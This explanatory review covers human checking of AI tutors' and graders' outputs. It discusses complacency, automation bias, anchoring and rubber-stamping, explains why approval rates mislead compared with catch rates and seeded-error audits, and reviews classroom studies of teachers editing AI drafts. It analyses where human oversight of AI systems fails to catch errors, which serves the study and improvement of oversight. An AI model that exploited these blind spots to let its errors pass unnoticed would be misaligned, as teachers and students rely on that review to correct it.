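# Human Checking of AI Tutors' Answers: When Teachers and Students Stop Verifying

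## What does it mean to check an AI tutor's answer, and how can checking be measured?

Human checking of AI tutors means that people examine the explanations, feedback and grades that educational software produces, and correct the ones that are wrong. Many schools and universities let software write a draft and rely on the teacher who approves it to stop wrong answers before students learn from them. Students who receive a worked solution can also check it against the textbook, though they may simply copy it down. Research on checking comes from education, the psychology of people who supervise machines, and law, because regulators have to decide when a person's approval of a machine's output is meaningful.

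### From hint systems to chat tutors

The oldest software in this family is the intelligent tutoring system, a program that guides a student through a problem step by step with hints and feedback. VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* describes such programs as two loops. The outer loop runs once for each task, such as a multi-step algebra problem. The inner loop runs once for each step the student takes, giving feedback or a hint and updating the program's estimate of what the student can do. The outer loop then uses that estimate to pick a suitable next task. In the classic systems, people wrote the hints and the rules for judging a step in advance, so an editor could in principle read them all before any student saw them.

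Automated essay scoring software assigns marks to written answers. Developers typically fit the program to essays that human readers have already marked, and it then predicts a mark for each new one. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, name C-rater, E-rater, Intelligent Essay Assessor, IntelliMetric and LightSIDE as widely used engines, and warn that these can misscore work or embed bias. A mark alone gives a teacher very little to check. To find out whether 5 out of 10 is right, the teacher has to read the essay, which is the job the software was supposed to take over.

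Today's chat-based tutors run on large language models, programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and write a new reply to each message. A developer can test the model beforehand on sample questions, but the reply a particular student gets can be checked only after the model has written it, either before or after it reaches the student.

### Where a person can step in

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system's operation and output and intervening when needed to reduce risk. They say that to intervene, people must understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to change it. They also distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects or stops individual outputs before they cause harm, from systemic oversight, in which people study many outputs together and then retrain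 or redesign the system. Both are possible in educational software.

In the strictest arrangement, a reviewer must approve, edit or reject each AI output before it reaches the student. The chat tutor in the trial that the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* worked this way. Tutoria, the feedback platform that Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) studied in *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, also has the teacher tag a student's short answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect before the language model drafts feedback from that tag. The teacher can then accept, edit or rewrite the draft. Since the teacher has already judged the student's work, only the explanation remains to check.

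In grading, teachers usually see a suggested mark that they may revise. Goulas and colleagues tested a simplified version of this arrangement in an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a preassigned mark of 5 out of 10, and a list showing which of the answer's five parts were correct. The list implied a fair mark of either 8 or 2, so the suggested mark was always three points off. Teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

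Having people read every essay is expensive, so an institution may have them re-score a sample instead. The useful form of this is a second read, in which a person independently scores work that a machine has already scored. The second read gives the institution an estimate of how often the machine is wrong, and so grounds for retraining or withdrawing it. This is systemic oversight in Gaube and colleagues' sense. It corrects few marks directly. If people re-score one essay in ten and make no mistakes themselves, they fix about a tenth of the wrong marks, and students whose essays fall outside the sample get no correction.

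Another way to save labour is to send a person only the cases that an automatic check has flagged. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), which describes an automated reviewer for AI-written feedback, treats the automated review as a safeguard rather than a guarantee. It calls for quality thresholds set by people, periodic human audits and clear escalation rules for feedback that fails a check. Suppose the automatic check flags 60% of the wrong drafts and the teacher corrects 80% of those. Together they stop 48% of the errors (0.6 × 0.8), and even a teacher who corrected every flagged error would stop only 60%. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, lists it as a flawed assumption in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that automated systems can be relied on to hand unusual cases to a person. The systems are often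 poorly equipped to assess the limits of their own competence.

Finally, students can report errors. *Dean of LLM Tutors* recommends that students and teachers know when software has written the feedback, and that they be able to question, revise or override it. Reports cost the school almost nothing, but they come only from students who notice an error, and students who would complain about a mark that is two points too low probably won't report one that is two points too high.

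Student reports are also where a teacher's checking and a student's checking are easiest to confuse. A teacher who checks a draft normally knows the subject, is responsible for the result, and sees output meant for many students. A student who checks an answer often asked the question because they didn't know the answer, and sees only their own conversation. If a teacher misses an error, it reaches someone else, who may still notice it. If a student misses one, it has already reached its final reader, and the student has also skipped the reasoning that would have exposed it, which may have been the point of the exercise.

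Teachers' and students' checks also leave different records. Software logs a teacher's click on "approve", but a student who silently accepts an explanation usually leaves no trace, so a researcher has to infer acceptance from the student's next answer. Researchers also can't safely assume that the two checks are independent. If they were, and teachers caught 80% of errors and students caught a quarter, 15% would get past both. But the mistakes that fool a teacher are likely to be the plausible ones, which fool students as well, so the true figure would tend to be higher.

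### Complacency, automation bias, anchoring and rubber-stamping

Doubts about whether people can monitor machines are much older than AI tutors. Writing about industrial plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." Designers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to monitor whether it is working. But if engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person and take more factors into account, so the person cannot verify it in real time and can judge only whether it looks acceptable. And if the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for judging that either.

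How much of this applies in a classroom depends on the answer being checked. Suppose a chat tutor drafts a message saying that the median of 3, 9, 4, 8 and 6 is 4. Any mathematics teacher can see in seconds that the median is 6, because the numbers have to be put in order first. Checking this answer is tedious, but the teacher is competent to do it. Bainbridge's impossibility arises when the output goes beyond what the teacher knows, or when there are four hundred drafts to check in one free period. Her remarks on attention apply in either case. She wrote that an operator will not monitor a machine effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time, and cited vigilance experiments that put the limit of effective watching at about half an hour. The classic remedy was to make the operator keep a log, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Teachers could likewise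 click an approve button without noticing what the draft says.

The median example helps distinguish four terms. Complacency means monitoring a machine less closely because one expects it to be right. The complacent teacher glances at the draft, sees a tidy explanation and never works out the median. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. This fits a teacher's day fairly well. A human tutor with six chat windows open, for example, has five other chats competing for attention while checking an answer in one.

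Automation bias means following a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the available evidence would have shown it to be wrong. For example, a teacher works out that the median is 6, sees 4 on the screen, assumes the software uses a different convention, and sends the message. Human-factors researchers divide these mistakes into errors of commission, where a person acts on bad advice, and errors of omission, where a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Errors of omission are the kind to expect when teachers see only flagged cases. Parasuraman and Manzey observed that earlier work had typically treated complacency and automation bias as separate topics, and they proposed a single model that explains both through attention. In practice the two overlap. A teacher who half-reads a draft, for example, sees some of the evidence but doesn't use it.

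Outside psychology, people use "automation bias" more loosely. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) summarises the EU's AI Act as using the term for overtrust in AI outputs generally. The EDPS draws a conclusion from the term that matters for schools: if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

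Anchoring is the influence of a suggested number or answer on a later judgement, whether the suggestion comes from a machine or a person. A teacher who would have given an essay 8 might settle on 6 after seeing an AI system's suggested 5, but might do the same if a colleague had suggested it. Goulas and colleagues therefore told some teachers that an AI system had set the mark and others that a colleague had. They report that teachers anchored strongly on the supplied mark whether it was too harsh or too lenient. Their design is better at comparing the two labels than at measuring the size of the influence, since all four groups of teachers saw a 5 and none marked the same exercise without a suggestion. If a teacher's grades move toward a suggestion regardless of who made it, teaching that person to distrust AI will not help much, but hiding the suggestion until the teacher has marked the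 work might.

Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without examining them well enough to notice errors. It describes a reviewer's behavior, whereas complacency, automation bias and anchoring describe the reviewer's mental state. Trust in the machine can lead to rubber-stamping, but so can pressure from management. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records against welfare claims and issued debt notices, employees were formally responsible for validating the notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because management's targets rewarded volume over accuracy. In Poland's public employment service, where an algorithm sorted job seekers into categories of support, some local managers discouraged or forbade advisers from overriding it, so an adviser could approve an output even after spotting an error in it.

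The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), in *Meaningful human involvement*, sets a legal test: whether a person can really influence a decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. In its hiring example, a manager trained to review every candidate's score studies the candidates that the software has coloured green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as rubber-stamped and therefore solely automated, although the same manager, using the same dashboard, was properly involved in the green decisions. The same person can therefore review some decisions properly and rubber-stamp others. A teacher, for example, could easily read every draft addressed to struggling students and approve those for the top set with little checking.

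In this literature, "over-reliance" means that a teacher or student accepted a wrong answer from the AI, whatever the reason. To tell complacency from automation bias, a researcher would also want to know whether the teacher opened the student's work and how long the draft stayed on screen, or better, whether the teacher had already reached their own answer.

### Approval rates, catch rates and what each can show

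Four terms describe the result of checking. Error prevalence, p, is the share of outputs under review that are wrong. The catch rate, c, is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects or blocks. The approval rate is the share of all outputs that the reviewer lets through unchanged. A false correction is a change that makes a correct output wrong.

If a share p of the drafts is wrong and the reviewer stops a share c of those, the share of all drafts that go out wrong is p(1 − c). This is the number a school should care about, and its formula doesn't include the approval rate.

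An invented example shows how badly the approval rate can mislead. A chat tutor produces 1,000 drafts, of which 20 are wrong, so p is 2%. Two reviewers each read all the drafts, and each edits 240 correct ones just to make the tone warmer. Reviewer A also catches 16 of the errors, while Reviewer B catches 4.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts caught | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
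| Wrong drafts sent to students | 4 | 16 |
| Correct drafts edited for tone | 240 | 240 |
| Drafts approved unchanged | 744 | 756 |
| Approval rate | 74.4% | 75.6% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 20% |
| Share of all drafts that go out wrong | 0.4% | 1.6% |

B lets through four times as many errors as A, but their approval rates differ by only 1.2 percentage points, so the rates alone don't show which reviewer was paying attention to the content. With the tone edits held at 240, a reviewer who caught every error would approve 74.0% of the drafts, and one who caught none would approve 76.0%. Catching errors can therefore change the approval rate by at most two points, which is the error prevalence. Differences in taste can change it much more. A reviewer who rewrote half of the correct drafts and missed all 20 errors would approve 51% and appear to be the most careful reviewer.

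Real edits seem to be mostly stylistic. Borchers and colleagues found that when teachers changed AI feedback, they often simplified it by turning long explanations into short corrections. Such edits may well improve the feedback, and they show that the teacher read the draft at least superficially, but they do not show that the teacher would have noticed a wrong median.

A high approval rate doesn't prove negligence either. If one draft in 1,000 is wrong, an ideal reviewer who rejects drafts only for errors approves 99.9% of them. A reviewer who approves every draft in a set that contains errors has caught none of them, but at any lower rate, we can't tell from the approval rate whether the reviewer is paying attention or rubber-stamping.

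The catch rate ignores errors that the reviewer introduces, and Gaube and colleagues stress that human oversight can introduce inaccuracies. If f is the share of correct drafts that the reviewer turns into wrong ones, the share of drafts that are wrong after review is p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f. If Reviewer A catches 16 errors but also spoils 10 of the 980 correct drafts, students receive 14 wrong messages instead of 4, still fewer than the 20 they would have received with no review. If A spoiled more than 16, the school would do better to send the drafts out unread.

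Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, give this a more general form using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals. It splits performance into sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias, which is how readily the person reports an error on given evidence. Suppose two graders each challenge 80% of the wrong marks they see, but one also challenges 2% of the right marks and the other 40%. They catch the same share of errors, but the second does so largely by challenging marks indiscriminately. The standard measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of wrong outputs challenged, F is the share of right outputs challenged, and z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The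 first grader's d′ is about 2.9 and the second's is about 1.1. Telling a reviewer to be more suspicious mostly shifts the response bias, so H and F rise together.

To apply the theory to tutoring logs, a researcher has to know why a reviewer changed a draft, because an edit for tone doesn't challenge the draft's correctness. Most logs record only that the text changed. Someone also has to decide what "wrong" means, which is trivial for a median but not for a comment on an essay. Similarly, Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that an analyst must choose a standard of fairness before classifying outputs as unfair.

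All of these measures except the approval rate require someone to know which outputs were wrong, including the ones the reviewer approved. Finding that out takes a lot of work, which helps explain why approval rates are much easier to obtain. Langer, Lazar and Baum describe the same choice facing regulators. The AI Act treats systems used in education as high-risk and requires that people can oversee them effectively. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had training and that there is a stop button, or can test whether overseers detect erroneous outputs and override them. The checklist takes little work, but Reviewers A and B would both pass it.

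Finding missed errors by auditing approved drafts takes a lot of reading when errors are rare. Among B's 756 approved drafts, 16 are wrong. An expert who re-read 100 of them at random would expect to find about two, and would have roughly a one in ten chance of finding none and concluding that B had missed nothing. The alternative is to know the errors beforehand. A school can place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the ordinary outputs, or researchers can do as Goulas and colleagues did and construct the student's work so that the right mark is known before any teacher sees it.

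## What do teachers do with AI drafts in real courses?

Teachers who review AI drafts in real courses typically change a tenth to a quarter of them. Most changes concern teaching style, such as dropping a question that would annoy the student, shortening an explanation or deleting an emoji. Researchers know much less about how many wrong drafts teachers let through. Four studies followed teachers working with a chat tutor, an essay-feedback tool, a class forum and a school grading platform. None measured what share of the wrong drafts teachers caught, though the essay study came closest.

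### Tutors approving a chat model's messages

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes a trial that ran from 13 May to 30 June 2025 in five UK secondary schools. The 165 students, aged 13 to 15, were already using Eedi, an online mathematics platform, in class for an hour a week. When a student got the first question of a study unit wrong, the platform gave them help. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive pre-written hints and 74 to chat with a tutor. For the chat group, the platform also randomly chose how the messages in each session were written. In some sessions, one of 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, wrote every message. In others, LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, drafted the messages and the tutor revised each one until they were happy to send it as their own. Students knew that tutors might use AI, but the screen looked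 the same in both kinds of session.

LearnLM's prompt contained the question, the student's wrong answer, the misconception behind it and an explanation of the right answer. The model had to lead the student to the right answer with questions, but it rarely had to work out the mathematics itself, so the tutors probably had few mathematical errors to catch.

Tutors sent 2,691 of the 3,617 drafts (74.4%) unchanged and edited or replaced the other 926. The paper's headline figure of 76.4% also counts drafts where the tutor changed only one or two characters, nearly always to remove or swap an emoji. The median edit changed 59 characters, or roughly ten words.

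After the trial, the researchers sorted the edits by their apparent purpose. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another Google model, labeled the edits first, and then researchers and two expert tutors checked the labels. Pacing accounted for 44.3% of the edits, factual or contextual clarity for 33.6%, and tone or persona for 19.5%. LearnLM tended to respond to a correct solution by asking the student to explain it, and pacing edits typically let the student move on. One tutor described students' usual reaction to being asked to explain: "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Tutors have to follow the conversation to make this kind of edit, so it is better evidence that they were paying attention than deleting an emoji is.

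Corrections of mistakes would fall under clarity, but the researchers' example of that category isn't a correction. LearnLM had asked what subtracting 0 from 20 meant in the context of a graph, and the tutor instead asked how many students were in the class. People other than the tutors assigned these labels afterwards by comparing two versions of a message, so the labels are a good guide to what changed but a weaker one to what the tutor was worried about at the time.

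Students learned well with both kinds of tutoring. The brackets show 95% credible intervals, the ranges that have a 95% probability of containing the true rate under the researchers' statistical model.

| Outcome after the help | Pre-written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM, reviewed by a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student got the same question right on the next try | 65.4% (63.8 to 66.9) | 91.2% (88.5 to 93.6) | 93.0% (90.4 to 95.3) |
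| Student got at least one later attempt in the unit right | 86.8% (85.7 to 88.0) | 94.9% (92.6 to 96.8) | 95.4% (93.1 to 97.1) |
| Student got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% (54.2 to 58.2) | 60.7% (55.8 to 65.4) | 66.2% (61.1 to 71.2) |

On the next unit, students did 5.5 percentage points better after a LearnLM session than after a session with a human tutor alone, but the uncertainty interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM was really ahead at 93.6%. The result is promising but not settled, especially as the 704 sessions compared came from at most 74 students. The trial also had no group that received LearnLM's drafts unreviewed. That group would matter most for a study of checking, because without it the results can't show how much the tutors' edits contributed.

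### What the count of five errors covers

The researchers also report that LearnLM made five factual errors in 3,617 messages (0.1%) and produced nothing harmful. The true error rate may be higher, because the search for errors seems to have covered only the messages that tutors had changed.

The paper is inconsistent about which drafts were audited. Its results section opens with an audit of the "full corpus" of drafts, but the methods section and the appendix on edits describe a narrower process. The researchers counted the approved messages and coded every edited or rewritten message, and tutors flagged errors as part of that coding. Neither the methods section nor the appendix describes anyone re-reading the 2,691 messages that tutors had approved unchanged.

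All five errors therefore come from messages that a tutor had already fixed, so they don't show what share of all errors the tutors caught. The tutors caught every error if the approved messages contained none, but only a third if those messages contained ten, which would be fewer than one error per 250 messages. The published data fit either case. The number of errors in the approved messages may well be small, given how much help the model had from its prompt. Re-reading those messages would settle the question and take about fifteen hours at twenty seconds each.

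The errors show what a tutor has to check. In one draft, LearnLM gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, which a mathematics teacher should spot at once. In another, it put the Chinese characters for "triangle" in an English sentence. In the remaining drafts, it got the question or the student's answer wrong. It asked for three numbers when there were two, quoted a student as answering "Certain" when the student had answered "Impossible", and gave the value of an answer option as 0.3 when it was 0.5. Messages like these read well on their own, so the tutor has to look back at the question or the student's answer to catch the errors. A tutor with several chats open will be tempted to skip that check.

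The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. The tutor who fixed the highest common factor changed a single character, from 2 to 3, so that draft is among the 76.4% that tutors approved with "zero or minimal edits".

### Differences between teachers

Borchers and colleagues found nearly the same approval rate with another tool in another country. Teachers using Tutoria accepted 1,050 of 1,349 drafts (77.8%) unchanged, in a mix of controlled studies and ordinary Brazilian classes. But teachers varied widely. Of the 117 teachers, 57 never edited a draft, while the most active tenth revised about two-thirds of theirs.

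Most teachers reviewed only a handful of drafts, so the numbers don't quite support the conclusion that half of the teachers were rubber-stamping. The average was 11.5 drafts with a standard deviation of 39.6, which means that a few teachers reviewed a great many. A teacher who edits 22% of drafts at random and sees just three has a 47% chance of editing none of them. To identify the rubber-stampers, we would need to look at teachers who had seen dozens of drafts and changed nothing or, better, at teachers who had seen a wrong draft.

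The drafts that teachers edited were about 48 words long, compared with 42 for the rest, and teachers cut them to 41. Borchers and colleagues also trained programs to predict from a draft's text alone whether a teacher would edit it. The best one scored 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, though the margin of error reached down to 0.54. Since the programs weren't given the student's answer, their predictions were presumably based on length and style more than mistakes. This fits with teachers reacting to how a draft reads, but they may also have checked whether it was right.

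### Teaching assistants and an essay checklist

A reviewer has far more to check in an essay than in a one-line chat message. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) studied an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. In early 2025, 354 students wrote two essays, and 11 teaching assistants commented on the drafts and graded the final versions. For the first essay, the researchers randomly assigned some assistants to use an AI tool called FeedbackWriter and the others a matching interface without AI. The two groups swapped for the second essay.

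FeedbackWriter works through a rubric of about 35 points that the essay should cover, such as recognising that almond milk and oat milk are substitutes. For each point, the OpenAI model GPT-4o highlights the relevant sentences, judges whether the essay meets the point, and drafts a comment. A stock comment from earlier semesters appears beside the draft. To discourage over-reliance, the designers left the comment box empty, so the student receives no comment until the assistant inserts one of the two or writes a new one. However, the software fills in the judgement, which stands unless the assistant clicks to change it.

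Assistants left 88.7% of the judgements unchanged and reversed 11.3%. Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* cites the reversals as a sign of how important human oversight is. They show that the assistants weren't approving everything automatically, but the 88.7% would also include any judgements that nobody looked at.

The assistants edited the comments more freely. Of the 6,121 they sent, about half began as AI drafts and 22% as stock comments, and they reworked 806 after inserting them. They trimmed text, added hints, pointed students to a particular passage, and replaced several small comments with one about an underlying misunderstanding. In one case, a student had called two goods "substitutes" where the rubric required "substitutes in consumption". The AI draft asked a general question about the relationship, so the assistant added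 a more direct one, asking what kind of substitutes they were. This editing takes skill and knowledge of the subject, but it improves a comment that was already about a real gap.

Assistants gave students more feedback when they used FeedbackWriter. On first drafts of the first essay, they wrote 10.5 comments per student with it and 6.6 without it. On the second essay, they wrote 15.1 and 7.5. Students who received the AI-assisted comments also revised better, and their final drafts scored about five percentage points higher, an effect of half a standard deviation. They did no better on a quiz afterwards. The assistants spent the same amount of time on each essay with or without the AI.

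One weakness of the revision result is that the researchers scored the essays with the same GPT-4o procedure that had produced the suggestions, so a student who acted on an AI comment was likely to score well whether or not a human reader would have agreed. Lu and colleagues tested the procedure by having an expert judge 60 randomly chosen essays against the rubric. The expert spent more than 13 hours making 2,100 judgements and agreed with the AI on 84.6% of them.

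That test also offers the best available clue to whether wrong suggestions got past the assistants. If the expert was always right, about 15.4% of the AI's judgements were wrong, but the assistants changed only 11.3%. Even if every change fixed a real error, they caught at most 73% of the errors. Lu and colleagues also report an average of 2.83 flipped judgements per essay, or about 8% of all judgements across the 703 essays that assistants handled with AI, which would lower that maximum to roughly half. These limits are rough because the expert read only a sample of the essays, and another economist might have sided with the AI more often. Still, they suggest that the assistants missed a fair number of wrong judgements.

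Some inaccurate comments reached students too, though the AI-assisted feedback was, if anything, slightly more accurate than the feedback assistants wrote alone. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, rated 97.6% of the points in the AI-assisted feedback as accurate, compared with 96.0% in the assistants' unaided feedback. The inaccurate 2.4% could have come from the AI or from the assistant's additions.

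In interviews, the assistants showed a good sense of which errors they were likely to miss. FeedbackWriter tended to be too strict, marking points as missing when the student had made them, and assistants found these errors easy to overturn. They worried more about the opposite error, where the AI marks a missing point as met and so gives them no reason to look again. One said, "I might skip over something." All of the assistants said they formed their own view before looking at the AI's, which is the right way to avoid missing such errors, but the logs don't show whether they did so for all 35 points on every essay.

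Flips fell from more than four per essay on the first assignment to fewer than one on the second, probably because the AI made fewer mistakes. The instructors thought the second rubric was clearer and better broken down. Flagging attention is a less likely explanation, because different assistants used the AI each time.

Assistants also said that FeedbackWriter had caught student errors they would have overlooked. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), a study of university teaching assistants who received AI-written feedback drafts, reports that in 3.90% of submissions, assistants said they would have given a lower grade after seeing the draft. Some of them had presumably missed a mistake. Others may have been anchoring on a criticism that the student didn't deserve, and the assistants' own reports don't show which happened in each case.

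### Forum replies, including ones the instructor couldn't check

A class forum gives the reviewer more time, because students don't expect an instant reply. *Oversight in Action* (Qiao, Denny and Giacaman, 2024) describes AIDA, an assistant that drafted forum replies for a second-year programming course at the University of Auckland. The instructor types a command under a student's question, and can add instructions or choose course documents and old forum posts for the model, GPT-4, to use. AIDA then writes a private draft that the instructor can edit and publish.

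In the first six weeks, the course's only instructor used AIDA to answer 95 of 253 posts. More than half of those replies needed fewer than ten edits, and most of the edits were deletions. For example, when a student asked about a detail of an assignment, AIDA produced a long answer with a code example, and the instructor cut the code because the student hadn't asked for it.

These edit counts understate the instructor's corrections in some ways and overstate them in others. They cover only published drafts, so they leave out the ones the instructor rejected. For general programming questions, the instructor would usually delete the first draft and try again with more specific instructions. Some of the heaviest edits had nothing to do with quality. AIDA could post as an anonymous student, and the instructor sometimes generated a draft only to reply under the same anonymous name, then replaced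 the text with a sentence of their own.

The instructor also used AIDA instead of searching online for questions that they couldn't answer themselves. In those cases they couldn't compare the draft with an answer they already knew, which is the main way a review catches errors. They could only judge whether the explanation was coherent and sounded like the rest of the course. Bainbridge described the same problem for operators who can judge only whether a machine's decision looks acceptable. Online searches have problems too, but someone who reads several posts will often see people disagree, whereas AIDA gives one confidently worded draft.

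Programming teachers can check a draft by running its code. That would expose a program that doesn't work, but not a wrong explanation of a working one. Qiao and colleagues don't report how many of the 95 replies could be checked this way, or whether the instructor tested them. Students can't identify these replies either, because a reply looks like an expert's answer if it carries the instructor's name and like a classmate's if it is anonymous.

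The harm this does depends on how often the drafts are wrong, and on a forum they can be wrong often. Barghorn, Sotnikova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Mathematics Education*, trained a small language model on past questions and answers from a calculus course at the École polytechnique fédérale de Lausanne. Five calculus instructors rated its replies to 150 representative questions, and its accuracy was 75.3%. The researchers still used it in the course in autumn 2025, with the instructor endorsing, adding to or deleting its replies. In a survey of 105 students, respondents liked getting immediate answers but relied on the instructor's verification before trusting them. A student in a hurry the night before an exam may not wait for that verification, and when instructors review replies only after they are posted, some students will read errors before they are corrected.

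### School teachers and automated scores

In a pilot in Washington state, school teachers trusted an AI grader's comments far more than its marks. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 teachers who tried a platform called Colleague AI in 33 classrooms, mostly in subjects such as science, mathematics, English and Spanish. Students submitted 936 pieces of work, and in the typical classroom the AI graded more than 90% of submissions. Teachers could let students read the AI's feedback and resubmit before the teacher had reviewed anything.

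Teachers complained about the AI's scores. A marine biology teacher found that it had marked some students out of 20 on an assessment that was out of 10. An engineering teacher saw it take off points for things that weren't in the rubric. An English teacher's students asked why such positive comments came with such a low score. Teachers were happier with the written feedback, which several treated as a first draft to revise, and one science teacher thought it was better than their own. But when that teacher's students were asked whether the AI could grade all their work, they said no, because they wanted their teacher to read it.

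The comments may have been better than the scores, but errors in scores are also easier to notice. A mark of 20 on a 10-point assignment is obviously wrong, and a low score under a glowing comment gives the teacher a reason to check. A comment that misses an essay's main weakness looks fine to anyone who hasn't read the essay. Of the 13 teachers who returned surveys, 57% found the written feedback clear and actionable, 24% found it vague or unhelpful, and 18% called it incorrect or misleading. That 18% is only two or three people, and all of the teachers were volunteers, who may have been keener on AI than their colleagues.

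Some teachers checked the AI's work earlier, by reviewing the rubrics it wrote. More than 60% said they could use these, mostly after minor changes, and none reported making major ones. Spending a few minutes on a rubric could be more useful than spending the same time on individual scores, since a badly worded criterion affects every student in the class.

One engineering teacher compared the AI to a new teaching assistant, who gives students quick feedback while the teacher still reviews the work and decides the grade. Tian and colleagues logged submissions, resubmissions and whether teachers returned feedback through the platform. They don't report how many of the AI's scores the teachers changed, so it is hard to know how many of the other teachers worked this way.

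## How often do teachers correct a grade or judgement that is wrong?

Goulas and colleagues showed 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a wrong grade. On average, the teachers removed between a third and a little over half of the error, even though the screen showed which of the student's answers were right.

### A wrong grade beside the right answers

In an online survey that typically took about seven minutes, each teacher re-marked one exercise in their own subject, such as mathematics or Ancient Greek, that already had a grade of 5 out of 10. For about half of the teachers, four of the student's five answers were right, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one answer was right, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too generous. The researchers attributed the 5 at random to a colleague or an AI grading system, but they had devised the errors themselves with a focus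 group that included three educators. They had also checked that ChatGPT-4o made similar mistakes.

The researchers then measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged was 3 marks away.

| The suggested 5 was | Who had supposedly set it | Average distance from the fair grade | Highest possible share of teachers who gave exactly the fair grade |
|---|---|---|---|
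| Too harsh (fair grade 8) | A colleague | 1.39 | 54% |
| Too harsh (fair grade 8) | An AI system | 1.59 | 47% |
| Too generous (fair grade 2) | A colleague | 1.94 | 35% |
| Too generous (fair grade 2) | An AI system | 1.82 | 39% |

The averages don't show how many teachers corrected the grade. Among those who saw a colleague's harsh 5, the average distance from the fair grade would be about 1.39 if 54% had changed it to 8 and the rest had left it, or if every teacher had settled on 6.6. The last column therefore gives only the highest catch rate that fits each average, assuming that no teacher ended up further from the fair grade than the 5 was.

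Teachers corrected less of the error when the grade was too generous than when it was too strict, regardless of who had supposedly set it. Overly generous grades may also be more common, since Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* reports a study in which language models marked more generously than humans. However, FeedbackWriter, the Michigan essay tool, tended to be too strict.

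### How much the AI label adds

News coverage of the experiment focused on the difference between the two labels. Teachers who saw a harsh 5 ended up 1.39 marks from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had set it, and 0.20 marks further away, or 14% more, if they thought an AI had. The published figure of 22% comes from a regression that compares teachers of the same subject in the same county and adjusts for factors such as age, education and usual leniency. The regression raises the difference to 0.30 marks. Random assignment should already have made the groups similar, so it is a little surprising that the adjustments increased the effect by half. But the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference runs from 0.10 to 0.50 marks, which includes the unadjusted 0.20. The result also held when the researchers moved the fair grade up or down by a point.

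When the 5 was too generous, teachers came about 0.12 marks closer to the fair grade under the AI label. That difference could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from 0.64 marks closer to 0.41 marks further away, so the effect could still be as large as the one for harsh grades.

These differences are small compared with the error teachers left uncorrected when they thought a colleague had suggested the grade. For harsh grades, that error was 1.39 marks, five to seven times what the AI label added. If a school taught its staff to treat suggestions from colleagues and AI alike, most of the error would remain.

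The experiment had no group that marked the work unprompted, so anchoring may not explain the whole 1.39. Some teachers may have given the answers unequal weight, or allowed partial credit for a wrong one. Some may dislike giving anyone a 2, which would help explain the larger distances for generous grades. In comments at the end of the survey, teachers said they take illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances into account. One asked how to grade a child who would be married off at 12 if held back a year. Teachers who grade in these ways would miss the "fair" grade even if nobody had suggested a 5.

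Goulas and colleagues cite clusters of teachers' grades "at the benchmark grade" as evidence of strong anchoring. But elsewhere in the paper "benchmark" means the fair grade, so grades clustered there would come from teachers who had corrected the error. The 5 probably did still anchor teachers' grades, and probably strongly.

### Did teachers think a strict AI was a competent one?

To explain the effect of the AI label, Goulas and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect works through each of several attitudes. After grading, the teachers rated the supposed original grader from −5 to +5 on ability, intent, fairness, responsibility and how well they understood its reasoning. For harsh grades, perceived ability accounted for 0.22 of the 0.30 marks (73%) in this analysis, and perceived responsibility for 0.14 (47%). The percentages add up to more than 100 because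 the researchers estimated each attitude's share separately and the ratings overlap. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," says Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*.

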